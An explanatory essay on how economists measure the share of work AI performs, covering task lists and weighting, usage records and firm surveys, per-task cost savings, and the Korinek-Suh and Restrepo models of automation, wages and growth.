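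Korinek and Suh chose their 60.8 percent rather than measuring it. They set it, together with the amount of capital, so that workers in the model would receive about 66 percent of income, roughly as they do in reality. Machines can do 61 percent of tasks in the model but earn only 34 percent of income because capital is plentiful in the starting economy, which makes each automated task cheap. Spending on an automated task is only about a third of spending on a task that still needs a person.

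Other economists tie the automated share directly to income. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), as in the simplest form of Zeira's model, a sector's labour share is one minus its automated share. In the 2026 model's substantial case, AI does 9 percent of human work outright, which is 5.4 percent of all spending, so the automated share would rise from 40 to 45.4 percent on this scale. Automation in 2030 could therefore be accurately reported as either 9 percent or 45 percent, depending on the measure.

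With a long historical list of tasks, even a fast change looks like a small addition to what machines already do. A list that begins in 2024 shows AI's contribution clearly but leaves out the large-scale automation that earlier generations lived through.

The weights can also go out of date. Korinek and colleagues keep the 2024 weights throughout, but AI makes the tasks it performs cheaper. In the substantial case, an instance done with AI costs 36 percent less. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, customers buy only about 25 percent more of that work, so spending on it falls by a fifth. If wages and the cost of capital otherwise stay the same, work that earned 12 percent of pay in 2024 would account for about 10 percent of current spending on the same tasks. In the extreme case, the share would fall from 30 percent to about 22 percent. Measuring AI's share by current spending would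 therefore underestimate how much work it had taken over, and the error would grow as AI got cheaper.

### How big a task is

O*NET lists an economist's tasks in broad terms, such as teaching theories of economics. Korinek and Suh break these down into much smaller tasks that never change, which they call "atomistic". Teaching includes recalling theories, preparing slides, producing speech, understanding students' questions, grading problem sets and many other atomistic tasks.

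The size of the unit affects how much work appears to be automated. Suppose a task has ten equal parts and AI can do six of them alone. If a list counts each part as a separate task, 60 percent of the work is automated. O*NET's list counts the whole as one task that a person does with AI's help, so the automated share is zero, even though the work is the same. The value of ψ is supposed to describe how people use AI, but it depends partly on how finely the work is divided.

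It also determines whether new tasks can exist at all. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems, would ordinarily count as a new task. Korinek and Suh argue that it only recombines tasks people did long before AI, such as deciding what output one wants, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. Their framework has no equivalent of the reinstatement ratio, and the automated share can only rise. People keep their work only if some of the old small tasks remain too hard for machines, or if society decides to leave them to people.

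A list of larger tasks does gain new entries, but slowly. O*NET's *Emerging Tasks* file draws on workers' reports of tasks missing from the survey list for their occupation. Analysts review these reports and either revise an existing task or add a new one. As of release 27.3, the file had 236 entries, while the full catalogue contains nearly 19,000 tasks. A low count could mean that little new work is appearing, or that workers and analysts haven't yet described it. Anyone who estimates the reinstatement ratio from such a list has to decide which explanation applies.

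If the list of tasks grows, the automated share can fall even when no automated task returns to people. For example, if machines do 10 of 100 equally important tasks and people then take on 10 new ones, the share drops from 10 to about 9 percent. Korinek and colleagues avoid this by measuring everything against the 2024 total and entering new tasks separately through ρ. They also assume that new tasks arise in the cognitive occupations that lost the old ones and that employers fill them immediately. A new task therefore counts as a full replacement even if the person who lost the old one couldn't do it.

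Lists of tasks of any size tend to leave out the work of joining the tasks together. A hospital discharge involves a diagnosis, a prescription and a letter, but someone also has to notice when the letter contradicts the prescription. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models part of this work as a hand-off cost, the time lost when one worker passes work to the next. In its example of a job with three tasks, hiring three specialists is cheapest if there are no hand-off costs. When hand-offs take time, it is cheaper to hire a single worker, who is more skilled and more expensive, for the first two tasks.

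If passing work between a person and software also takes time and effort, adding up tasks one at a time can overstate or understate the savings from automation. Software that does only the second task may save little, because a person has to prepare its input and check its output. Software that does the first two also removes the hand-off between them, so it can save more than their combined weight would imply. The 2026 model can represent this extra work only as a lower gain per task, which affects output and wages but leaves the 12 percent unchanged.

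## How the share is measured today

Nobody measures the AI-performed share directly. A law firm may know how many contracts its staff reviewed last month, but it rarely records how many they reviewed with AI. Researchers therefore estimate the share from partial evidence, such as ratings of what AI could do, records of what people ask it to do, and surveys of firms and workers. The 2026 model's scenarios start from 1.4 percent, an estimate that combines several of these sources. The true figure could plausibly be two or three times as high.

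### Ratings of what AI could do

Much of the research on exposure builds on ratings from early 2023 that Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock published in *GPTs are GPTs*. They asked whether a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, could at least halve the time each task takes. Anthropic uses a version of their scale that gives half weight to tasks where the model would need extra software. Computer and mathematical occupations score 94 percent, and office and administrative occupations 90 percent.

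The ratings are based on the LLMs of early 2023, so they probably understate what current AI can do. People also use AI for fewer tasks than are rated feasible. Authorising drug refills and giving pharmacies prescription information is rated fully feasible, for example, but Anthropic had no record of Claude doing it. Legal rules, missing software or the need for a person to check the result can stop people from using AI for a feasible task.

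Newer ratings, including those by Mouchel and colleagues, still depend on how much weight they give tasks that need extra software. Anthropic also cites a prominent attempt to identify which US jobs could move abroad, which rated about a quarter of them as vulnerable. A decade later, most of those jobs had seen healthy employment growth.

### Records of what people ask AI to do

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic built an index called observed exposure, which measures use instead of feasibility. McCrory also worked on the 2026 model. They start with the tasks rated feasible in 2023 and keep those with enough work-related use in Claude's records. Tasks that people hand over to Claude count in full, and tasks they do with its help count half. Massenkoff and McCrory then average the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the time workers spend on them. If people in an occupation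 spend 50 percent of the week on tasks that Claude does outright, 30 percent on tasks it helps with and the rest on tasks with no recorded use, the occupation scores 65 percent (50 plus half of 30).

Computer programmers score 75 percent on this index and data entry keyers 67 percent. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, work in occupations that score zero. Computer and mathematical occupations as a group score 33 percent, about a third of their feasibility rating. Korinek and colleagues report that the index averages 22 percent in cognitive occupations, 1 percent in all others and 14 percent overall.

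Observed exposure has some outside support. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projected job growth from 2024 to 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in observed exposure, while the 2023 ratings alone show no link. This is weak evidence, because the bureau's past projections have predicted job growth little better than extrapolating earlier trends would have.

The index depends heavily on its cut-off. Once a task appears often enough in Claude's usage records, it counts the same whether people use AI for 2 percent or 80 percent of its instances, while a task just below the cut-off counts as zero. Other statistics from usage records have the same problem. In the March 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reported that about 49 percent of jobs had seen at least a quarter of their tasks performed using Claude. A task can qualify even if most workers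 never use Claude for it, so this figure doesn't mean that Claude does a quarter of the work in half of all jobs.

The records also cover only one company's products, so a task that people do mainly with a rival assistant could score zero. Because Massenkoff and McCrory rely on the 2023 ratings, their index leaves out any task rated infeasible then, even if people now use Claude for it. Such tasks made up only 3 percent of recorded use, but their share could grow as AI improves.

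For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions. It asked them what share of their work tasks AI could already do entirely on its own. Their answers were generally higher than the observed exposure of their occupations and lower than the 2023 feasibility ratings. However, the survey left out infrequent users, and about 30 percent of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 4 percent of US workers.

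### Delegated and assisted work

Usage records are also the main evidence for the automation share of AI use (ψ). Anthropic classes conversations with Claude as automated or assisted, depending on how people work with it. On Claude.ai, its chat service, the automated share was 41 percent in January 2025, about 49 percent that August and 45 percent in November, according to the January 2026 edition of its report (Anthropic, 2026). Assisted use had risen slightly again by February 2026.

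Businesses that connect Claude to their own software through its programming interface (API) delegate more. In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77 percent of this use as automated. Anthropic reported that the share had fallen sharply by February 2026, but its programming tool, Claude Code, had grown to a large part of the sampled traffic. Some of the fall may reflect a different mix of users rather than a change in how individual users work.

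Anthropic's definition of automation is also looser than the 2026 model's. It includes conversations in which someone asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. These wouldn't count in the model, where AI does an automated instance without a worker, because a person is still giving instructions. By the model's definition, the automated share of chat use is probably below one half.

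Products that work more independently have the opposite effect. Anthropic found that the median chat that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that does so contains a single instruction. About two thirds of the gap in autonomy between the two products arises because people delegate more of the same work to Claude Code, and the rest because they use the two products to make different things.

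Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario sets ψ at 0.5, which resembles chat use, and their substantial scenario sets it at 0.75, which resembles API use in 2025. Their extreme scenario sets it at 0.9 and describes an economy where people routinely leave whole jobs to AI agents. No published split of all AI use at work shows where the whole economy falls between these values.

### Why 18 percent of firms doesn't mean 18 percent of work

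The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks, drawing on a sample of about 1.2 million. From November 2025 to February 2026 it added detailed questions about AI, and Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. About 117,000 businesses responded, a rate of around 10 percent. Random error is small with that many responses, but firms interested in AI may have been more or less willing to reply than others, which would bias the results.

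The following figures from around the end of 2025 all describe AI use at work:

| What the figure counts | Percent |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in a business function | 18 |
| Employees who work at those firms | 32 |
| Firms where workers use AI in their own tasks | 23 |
| Employees who work at those firms | 41 |
| Individuals who say they use generative AI for work | 41 |

The share of employees is higher than the share of firms because large firms use AI more. Neither measures the share of work that involves AI. A company with 100 employees that uses AI only to draft marketing emails counts as an AI-using firm, and all 100 employees count as working at one, even if AI is involved in only 1 percent of their work. Such limited use is common. Among firms that use AI, 57 percent use it in three or fewer business functions, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, and 66 percent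 use it only to assist with tasks. Among firms that have replaced tasks with AI, 71 percent have replaced only a small number.

The last row of the table comes from a separate survey of individuals, which *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares with the Census figures. This row is hard to reconcile with the one above it. If 41 percent of people use AI for work, the firms where somebody uses it should employ well over 41 percent of people, unless nearly everyone at those firms uses it. The surveys cover different groups, and managers who answer for a firm may not know what their staff do with chatbots.

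Wording can change the answer even more than the choice of respondent. The bureau used to ask whether firms used AI in producing goods or services, so a firm that used AI only for customer service could reasonably have answered no. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group notes that the share of firms answering yes to that question rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about any business function, and the share was about 18 percent at the end of the year. The Federal Reserve (2026) puts the earlier growth at 3.9 points in a year, or about one point a quarter, so most of the eight-point rise probably came from the new question.

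Under the new wording, AI use grew slowly at first. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts overall use between 17 and 20 percent from December to May. By early May, use was 39.7 percent in the information sector and around 14 percent in retail, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

A yes-or-no question also misses increases in use at firms that already use AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's service for organisations, through March 2026. It finds that use grew both because new firms joined and because existing customers used it more intensively. Both kinds of growth raise the share of work done with AI, but only the first raises the Census figure.

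### Paid work and the cost of automating it

Benchmarks such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test AI on the kind of work professionals do for pay, and people compare the results with a professional's. This is better evidence of ability than a rating, because the AI has to produce the work. A high score would support a higher affected share (m) but would be little evidence about diffusion (d). The assignments also come with instructions and files already prepared, and preparing them can be much of the work in an ordinary job.

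Usage records give a rougher idea of how well AI performs on the work people bring to it. Anthropic found that Claude succeeds at most of this work but fails more often on tasks that would take a person longer. Claude also judges whether each conversation succeeded, so its errors can affect both the work and the grade. Anthropic also reported that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users, and still about 4 points higher after allowing for differences in task, model, country and type of use. If experience is the cause, AI's measured ability could rise for a while even without better models.

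Even when AI can do a task, a firm may lose money by automating it. Korinek and colleagues don't model that case. In their model, every instance that AI can do outright is cheaper by the gain per task (a), and a firm would go back to a worker only if the cost of capital rose too far relative to wages. Tasks that AI can do only at a loss therefore have to be represented by a lower diffusion share.

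Computing is one of the costs of using AI for a task. Anthropic counted tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, in work conversations. Conversations about the tasks of the best-paid third of occupations typically used about twice as many tokens as those about the lowest-paid third. Pay is only loosely related to token use, however. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

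*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Counted in hours, AI was doing about 86 percent of the work. But even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so human attention limits how much of that output the company can use. Hours are a poor basis for measuring the share of work AI performs, because an hour of an agent's time is not worth an hour of a person's.

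Firms may also have to reorganise before automation becomes profitable. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said the most valuable uses often involved changing roles and workplaces to suit it. Comparing the price of a single task with and without AI leaves out the cost of this reorganisation.

### How much AI saves on a task

Estimates of the gain per task come mainly from field trials and chat records, which give very different results. In a field trial, some workers get an AI tool and researchers compare their output with that of similar workers without it. Korinek and colleagues use such trials and studies of leading firms to set a starting gain of 0.30 in the modest scenario, 0.35 in the substantial one and 0.45 in the extreme one. These gains are equivalent to cost reductions of 26, 30 and 36 percent. Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory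 estimate a gain of 1.6 from conversations with Claude, equivalent to a cost reduction of about 80 percent. The starting gains are about a quarter of the chat-based estimate, and even the extreme scenario reaches only half of it by 2030.

Unrecorded work could explain the difference. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand and 12 minutes in a conversation with Claude, a gain of 1.6 in natural logs. If the user then spends half an hour checking and correcting the result, the task takes 42 minutes in total and the gain falls to about 0.36, close to the substantial scenario's starting value. Chat records also overrepresent tasks for which people already expect AI to be useful.

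Field trials, by contrast, can understate the gain. They often average over all of a worker's tasks, including those the tool didn't help with, whereas the gain in the 2026 model applies only to the task instances that people do with AI. Trials also take time to run and publish, so the tools they test are usually out of date. The gain on today's AI-performed work could well be above 0.45, but a figure of 1.6 for the whole task is hard to defend without evidence on what happens after the conversation with the AI ends.

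The choice affects how much AI should already have changed the economy. In the 2026 model, the rise in TFP from AI is approximately labour's 60 percent share of income multiplied by the AI-performed share and the gain. At the mid-2026 share of 1.4 percent, AI would have raised TFP by about 0.25 percent with a gain of 0.30, and by about 1.3 percent, more than a normal year's growth, with a gain of 1.6.

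### How the 2026 model sets its starting point

Korinek and colleagues set m at 0.14, the overall average of observed exposure. For d, they start with the Census figures of 18 percent of firms and 32 percent of employees, then reduce the value to 0.10 because firms use AI on few tasks and only for some instances of each. They give no formula for this reduction. If AI-using firms employ 32 percent of workers and affected work is spread evenly, a d of 0.10 means those firms use AI for about 31 percent of the instances it can affect. That rate is possible, but none of the surveys measures it.

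The 2030 values of m come from a different source, Eloundou and her co-authors' feasibility ratings. Korinek and colleagues chose 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to represent the low end, the middle and nearly the high end of those ratings. On a middle reading, LLMs could already affect 30 percent of work in 2023. The rise from 0.14 to 0.3 in the substantial scenario could therefore come entirely from wider use of AI for work where it was already feasible in 2023, without any improvement in what AI can do.

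That would be a reasonable account of how AI use spreads, and Massenkoff and McCrory expect observed use to grow towards the feasible level. But Korinek and colleagues define m as what AI can affect, and they say their scenarios differ partly in capability. Taken literally, the ratings imply that the LLMs of 2023 could already affect nearly as large a share of tasks as even the extreme scenario assumes. Better AI would then matter mainly by saving more on each task and doing more of the work alone.

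The change of measure affects how fast the economy is growing by 2030 but not how large it is, because its size depends on the 2030 values. On the S-shaped curves that Korinek and colleagues use, the AI-performed share in the substantial scenario rises from about 7.1 percent at the start of 2029 to 12 percent a year later. If m had been 0.3 all along, the share would have risen from about 8.6 percent to the same 12 percent. AI would have taken on 3.4 percent of human work that year instead of 4.9 percent, so growth would have been lower than the reported 5.4 percent.

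Observed exposure also causes a problem at the start, because m × d may subtract the same unused work twice. Suppose an economy has 100 equally paid tasks, and AI can affect 30 of them. If people use AI for 14 of those 30, and for a fifth of the instances of each, AI's share of all work is 2.8 percent. An economist can reach that figure by multiplying 14 percent by 20 percent, or 30 percent by 9.3 percent, the average use across all 30 feasible tasks. But multiplying 14 percent by 9.3 percent gives only 1.3 percent, because the 16 feasible tasks that nobody uses AI for lower both numbers.

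Whether the 2026 model makes this error depends on what its 10 percent refers to. The Census survey includes firms that don't use AI, whatever tasks they could use it for, which suggests that the 10 percent is an average over all feasible work. In that case, the matching m is the feasibility rating, not 0.14. The half weight for assisted use is a clearer inconsistency, since the model's AI-performed share is supposed to count assisted instances in full. If half of all use is assistance, removing that discount raises m to about 0.19.

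| Assumptions for mid-2026 | m | d | AI-performed share, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2026 model | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.4 |
| Assisted use counted in full | 0.19 | 0.10 | 1.9 |
| Middle feasibility rating | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| Near the top of the feasibility ratings | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5.0 |
| Middle feasibility rating, half the diffusion | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.5 |

The last row shows that 1.4 percent could be roughly right even if the method is wrong. If AI-using firms do only about 16 percent of their affected work with AI, instead of 31 percent, the lower diffusion share almost cancels the higher affected share. Counting how often workers do particular tasks with and without AI would narrow the range far more than another survey of which firms use AI.

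Anyone who later checks the economy against these scenarios will also need to measure the share the same way the starting value was measured. In the 2026 model, m at the start of 2028 is about 0.16 in the modest scenario, 0.20 in the substantial one and 0.29 in the extreme one. An economist who used the middle feasibility rating of 0.3 in 2028 would conclude that the economy was on the extreme path, even though the same rating would have given 0.3 in 2023.

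## Ordinary growth and full automation as paths of the automated share

An estimate of the automated share, such as 1.4 percent of work in mid-2026, is only a starting point for a scenario. A scenario builder must also assume how fast the share rises and whether it can ever reach 100 percent. Korinek and Suh derive the path from an assumption about how difficult human work gets. Korinek and colleagues instead choose a value for 2030 and draw an S-shaped curve to it.

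### Tasks in order of difficulty

Korinek and Suh rank all the small tasks in human work by difficulty, measured as the amount of computation a machine needs to do them. This ranking differs from the one most people would choose. For example, walking over uneven ground, which people do without thinking, takes a great deal of computation, while adding two numbers takes a single operation.

Machines can do every task below a certain point on this line, called the frontier, and only people can do the tasks above it. Korinek and Suh assume that the frontier, I, rises exponentially, as computing power has done for decades:

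I = I₀ × e^(gt)

Here I₀ is the starting position, g is the growth rate and t is the number of years. Φ (phi) is the share of tasks below the frontier, which is the automated share in this model.

The path of the automated share, Φ, depends on how tasks are distributed by difficulty and on how fast the automation frontier moves. If there is a hardest human task, which Korinek and Suh call bounded complexity, the frontier reaches it on a definite date and automation is complete. If complexity is unbounded, tasks become rarer with difficulty but never run out, so people always have some left to do.

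The main argument for bounded complexity is that the brain's finite computing capacity must limit what people can do. On the other side, the blogger lydianottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, cites the economist Phil Trammell's remark that many people today do narrow versions of a scribe's or philosopher's work, which would once have counted as less than 1 percent of all tasks. Human work may keep dividing into new specialties in this way. Korinek and Suh would reply that the new jobs recombine small tasks that people could already do.

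Korinek and Suh also give a social reason why some tasks might never be automated. A society may want its priests, judges and lawmakers to be human even if AI could do their jobs. They doubt that every such preference would last, because leaving trials to human judges would be hard to defend if AI judges were demonstrably fairer.

### Four paths for the share

All four of Korinek and Suh's paths start with machines able to do 60.8 percent of tasks, which leaves 39.2 percent for people. In business as usual, complexity is unbounded and the human share is I^(−λ), where λ describes how quickly tasks thin out with difficulty. The human share therefore shrinks at a rate of λ × g, which Korinek and Suh set at 1 percent a year:

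1 − Φ = 0.392 × e^(−0.01t)

At that rate the human share takes 69 years to halve, and it never reaches zero.

The two AGI paths have bounded complexity, with Φ equal to the logarithm of I divided by the logarithm of the hardest task's complexity. The logarithm of an exponentially rising frontier rises in a straight line, so Φ does too:

1 − Φ = 0.392 × (1 − t/T)

T is the number of years until full automation. Korinek and Suh set it at 20 or 5, the ends of the range Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023 for the arrival of AGI.

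In the fourth path, machines take over many tasks in a short burst, but a long tail remains, perhaps because of law or custom. The automated share is a weighted average of the other two kinds of path:

Φ = ω × Φ(bounded) + (1 − ω) × Φ(unbounded)

The weight ω determines how much of the work is automated during the burst. In the last column below, ω is set to 0.75 for illustration, and the bounded part finishes after 5 years.

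| Automated share, percent | Business as usual | AGI in 20 years | AGI in 5 years | Burst, then long tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60.8 | 60.8 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| After 3 years | 62.0 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 78.7 |
| After 5 years | 62.7 | 70.6 | 100 | 90.7 |
| After 10 years | 64.5 | 80.4 | 100 | 91.1 |
| After 20 years | 67.9 | 100 | 100 | 92.0 |

After three years, the automated share of tasks, Φ, differs by less than 5 percentage points between business as usual and the 20-year path. An economist who measured Φ with an error of a few points could easily confuse the two, even though people eventually keep a third of all tasks under business as usual and none on the 20-year path.

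### When labour stops being scarce

To turn the share into output and wages, Korinek and Suh let one unit of capital do as much of an automated task as one unit of labour. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and with workers doing only the tasks that machines can't do, output is

Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

where A is the level of productivity, K is capital and L is labour.

The economy starts with 4.6 units of capital and 1 unit of labour. Firms spread the capital over the 60.8 percent of tasks that machines can do, at about 7.6 units per task, and the labour over the other 39.2 percent, at about 2.6 units per task. Labour is the scarce input, and a unit of labour earns nearly nine times as much as a unit of capital.

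As the frontier advances, the same capital has to cover more tasks while the same workers crowd into fewer. Tasks of both kinds get equal amounts when

Φ = K/(K + L)

With the starting amounts, this threshold is 4.6/5.6, or 82 percent. Beyond it, there are more workers than the human-only tasks need, so some go back to tasks that machines can also do. There they compete with machines one for one, and every worker's wage falls to what a unit of capital earns. Output is then A × (K + L).

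The effect on wages is large, as the formulas show if capital stays at 4.6:

| Automated share, percent | Output (start = 100) | Wage (start = 100) | Labour share, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60.8 | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| 70 | 119 | 83 | 46 |
| 80 | 131 | 44 | 22 |
| 82 | 131 | 36 | 18 |
| 100 | 131 | 36 | 18 |

Wages have lost almost two thirds of their value by the time machines can do 82 percent of tasks. Automating the remaining 18 percent has no further effect, because there isn't enough capital to use it. With this much capital, wages peak when about 58 percent of tasks are automated, slightly below the starting share. So from the start of every simulation, wages can rise only if people build more machines.

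More capital raises the threshold, from 90 percent with 9 units of capital per unit of labour to 95 percent with 19. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Workers do well as long as new machines arrive quickly enough to keep labour scarce. However, no amount of capital raises the threshold to 100 percent, so full automation always ends the scarcity of labour.

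### What happens to wages on each path

In the business-as-usual scenario, capital growth keeps up with automation. Output grows by about 2 percent a year, wages grow almost as fast, and the labour share declines a little.

In the 5-year case, wages collapse after about 3 years, two years before machines can do everything. Φ rises by 7.8 points a year, so if capital stayed the same, it would go from 60.8 percent to the threshold of 82 percent in 2.7 years. New investment delays the crossing slightly. In the 20-year case, Φ rises by only 2 points a year. Wages rise slightly at first, then collapse, again before automation is complete.

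After the collapse, wages stay at A, which Korinek and Suh set at 0.5, compared with a starting wage of about 1.4 implied by their formula. Output grows without limit in both AGI cases, and nearly all of it goes to the owners of capital.

In the burst case, wages collapse much as they do in the 5-year case, but they later recover. Capital keeps accumulating after the burst, while the frontier passes few new tasks each year. Around year 9 there is enough capital to make labour scarce again, and wages start to rise. With the illustrative weight of 0.75, people keep about 9 percent of tasks after the burst, so the recovery needs roughly ten units of capital per unit of labour. A government in year 4 couldn't tell from wages alone whether it faced a slump of several years or a permanent loss.

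These results depend on people always being able to make more capital. In one extension, Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives 10 percent of income. Wages then peak after about 10 years even on the business-as-usual path, where humans never run out of tasks, and labour stops being scarce after 25 years. Growth eventually stops as well.

### Where 2 percent and 18 percent come from

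The paper's two best-known numbers, growth of 2 percent a year in business as usual and 18 percent a year after AGI, both follow from short formulas.

With plenty of capital, output in business as usual depends on how quickly machines relieve people of tasks. Suppose they take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks. The same workers can now put about 1 percent more labour into each task they still do. Those tasks are also about 1 percent fewer, so they hold back total output less. With an elasticity of 0.5, the two effects add up to 2 percent. The general formula for growth is

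λg/(1 − σ) = 0.01/(1 − 0.5) = 0.02

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. With an elasticity of 0.2, the same pace of automation would produce growth of only 1.25 percent. The match with historical growth therefore depends on two chosen numbers, the 1 percent and the 0.5.

Once labour is no longer scarce, growth depends on how fast people accumulate capital:

(A − ρ − δ)/η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2 = 0.18

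Each unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year (A), of which 0.1 replaces worn-out machines (δ). This leaves a return of 40 percent, compared with about 6 percent at the start of the simulation, when machines still depend on scarce workers. Korinek and Suh subtract 4 percentage points from the 40 percent for people's impatience to consume (ρ), then divide the result by 2, which represents how strongly people prefer steady consumption over waiting for more later (η).

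The formula doesn't include any measure of AI or the variable T, so growth ends up at 18 percent in both the 5-year and 20-year cases. If a unit of capital produced 0.3 units of output a year instead of 0.5, growth would be 8 percent, and at 0.2 it would be 3 percent. At 18 percent growth, the formula implies that people invest 56 percent of output, compared with the roughly 26 percent they would need to invest for 2 percent growth from the starting point.

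*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the 20-year case as one of its GDP scenarios, with growth rising from about 2 percent to 18 percent a year and staying there from 2045. At 18 percent, an economy is more than five times as large after a decade. That growth rate mainly reflects assumptions about how productive capital is and how much people save, though a reader could easily mistake it for an estimate of what AGI would do.

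The same 18 percent determines how fast automation can go before it hurts workers in the unbounded case. Korinek and Suh find that long-run wage growth depends on the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year:

| Remaining human tasks automated per year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1 percent (business as usual) | 2 percent |
| 9 percent | 18 percent |
| 12 percent | 12 percent |
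| 15 percent | 6 percent |
| More than 18 percent | None; wages fall to A and stay there |

Faster automation is better for wages up to a rate of 9 percent, because it lets the economy use capital that would otherwise be underused. Above 9 percent, investment can't keep up, and each extra point of automation lowers wage growth by two points. The paper gives a long-run labour share of 100 percent for rates between 9 and 18 percent. This looks like a mistake, because output in that range grows by 18 percent and wages grow more slowly, so with a fixed number of workers the labour share must fall towards zero.

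The rate of automation is λ × g, so a slow frontier protects wages exactly as well as a thick tail of difficult tasks. The two versions of Korinek and Suh's abstract reflect this. One says that wages can rise forever if the tail is thick enough, and the other, at the National Bureau of Economic Research, says that they can if automation is slow enough.

A government could also slow automation deliberately. In the 20-year case, one that wanted the fastest possible wage growth would start doing so around year 14. Wages would then keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually almost everything it could have produced.

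### When machines can do all the essential work

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can do all valuable work given enough compute, and asks what the economy would look like in the long run. He classes work as bottleneck work if growth stalls without more of it, as with producing energy, moving goods and maintaining infrastructure. The rest is supplementary work, and his possible examples include hospitality, crafts and the work of academic economists. Restrepo has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

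As compute becomes abundant, AI takes over all bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Some supplementary work may stay with people permanently. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers, and A is now the output from one unit of compute. People and computers add to output separately, instead of depending on each other. Output therefore ends up growing at the same rate as compute. Korinek and Suh get their long-run growth rate from saving, whereas Restrepo's comes from whatever growth in compute a reader assumes.

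A worker's wage in this economy equals the value of the compute the worker saves. If replacing an accountant for an hour takes compute worth $30, the accountant can earn $30 an hour. The wage stays positive because compute has other uses, but the wage stops rising with output, so the labour share tends to zero. The same limit applies to supplementary work, because firms would automate it if its wage rose above the cost of the compute needed to do it.

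Wages depend less on whether any work remains for people than on whether growth requires that work. In Korinek and Suh's model, a long tail of human tasks supports rising wages because all tasks are complements, so a growing economy needs more of each. If the tasks left to people were mostly supplementary, people could keep their work for centuries without a rise in pay.

The labour share could still take many years to become small. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers could perform 10^21 operations per second as of 2023, and that a single human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18. Even at the low estimate, eight billion brains would have about 80,000 times the capacity of those computers. If brain capacity is a fair guide to the compute needed to replace a person, computing capacity would have to double every year for about 16 years to match that of the human population.

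Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it. They could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy has to pay them at least that much. This is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two models have different starting points. Restrepo's pre-AGI economy has no compute, and people produce everything by themselves. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers at the start already benefit from 4.6 units of capital, and their wage is about three times the 0.5 they would earn without any machines. Wages end up at exactly 0.5 after the collapse, which is the minimum that Restrepo's argument guarantees. Restrepo notes that his argument can fail if production needs other scarce resources, since a zone without AGI would have to compete for them.

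### Whether wages and profits set the pace

In Korinek and Suh's model, the frontier advances at a fixed rate, whatever happens in the economy. According to Lydianottingham's post, Trammell objects that high wages are themselves a reason to automate. In the business-as-usual scenario, a worker costs nearly nine times as much as a machine that could do the same amount of work, and the gap roughly doubles every 35 years, so firms would have more and more to gain from advancing the frontier. If they spent more on this, the human share of tasks would shrink by more than 1 percent a year, and labour's share of income could fall even with unbounded complexity.

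The objection is serious for a scenario in which wages rise forever, but it doesn't show how much automation would speed up. Harder tasks may also cost more to automate, and if that cost rose as fast as wages, the pace of automation could stay about the same. Korinek and Suh's baseline can't represent this, because in that model a machine does a hard task as cheaply as an easy one once the frontier has passed it.

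In what Restrepo calls a compute-binding transition, AI can already do a task, but firms wait to automate it until compute is cheap enough. If the compute needed to do an hour of a radiologist's work costs $200 and the radiologist earns $100 an hour, the hospital keeps the radiologist until the compute costs less than $100. In this kind of transition, workers move out of automated tasks gradually, and total wages rise throughout. In an algorithm-binding transition, compute is plentiful and firms automate each task as soon as someone works out how. Wages can jump up or down, and they always drop when firms automate the last task that a group of workers can do.

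Korinek and Suh examine a similar delay in an extension where each task needs its own kind of capital. If a breakthrough suddenly makes many tasks automatable, people keep doing them at first because the computers needed for those tasks have not been built yet. Wages fall as the computers arrive, then rise again once no workers are left in those tasks. After a sudden advance in AI, the share of tasks it performs may therefore rise more slowly than the share it can perform.

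Automation can also slow itself down if it cuts labour income too quickly, because part of the investment in machines comes from workers' savings, as Edhan and Hellman (2026) point out in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*. They define "breakaway" as the point at which the owners of capital and AI systems save enough to finance further automation without workers. An advance in automation can bring breakaway closer even if it lowers total output, as long as it shifts enough income to those owners.

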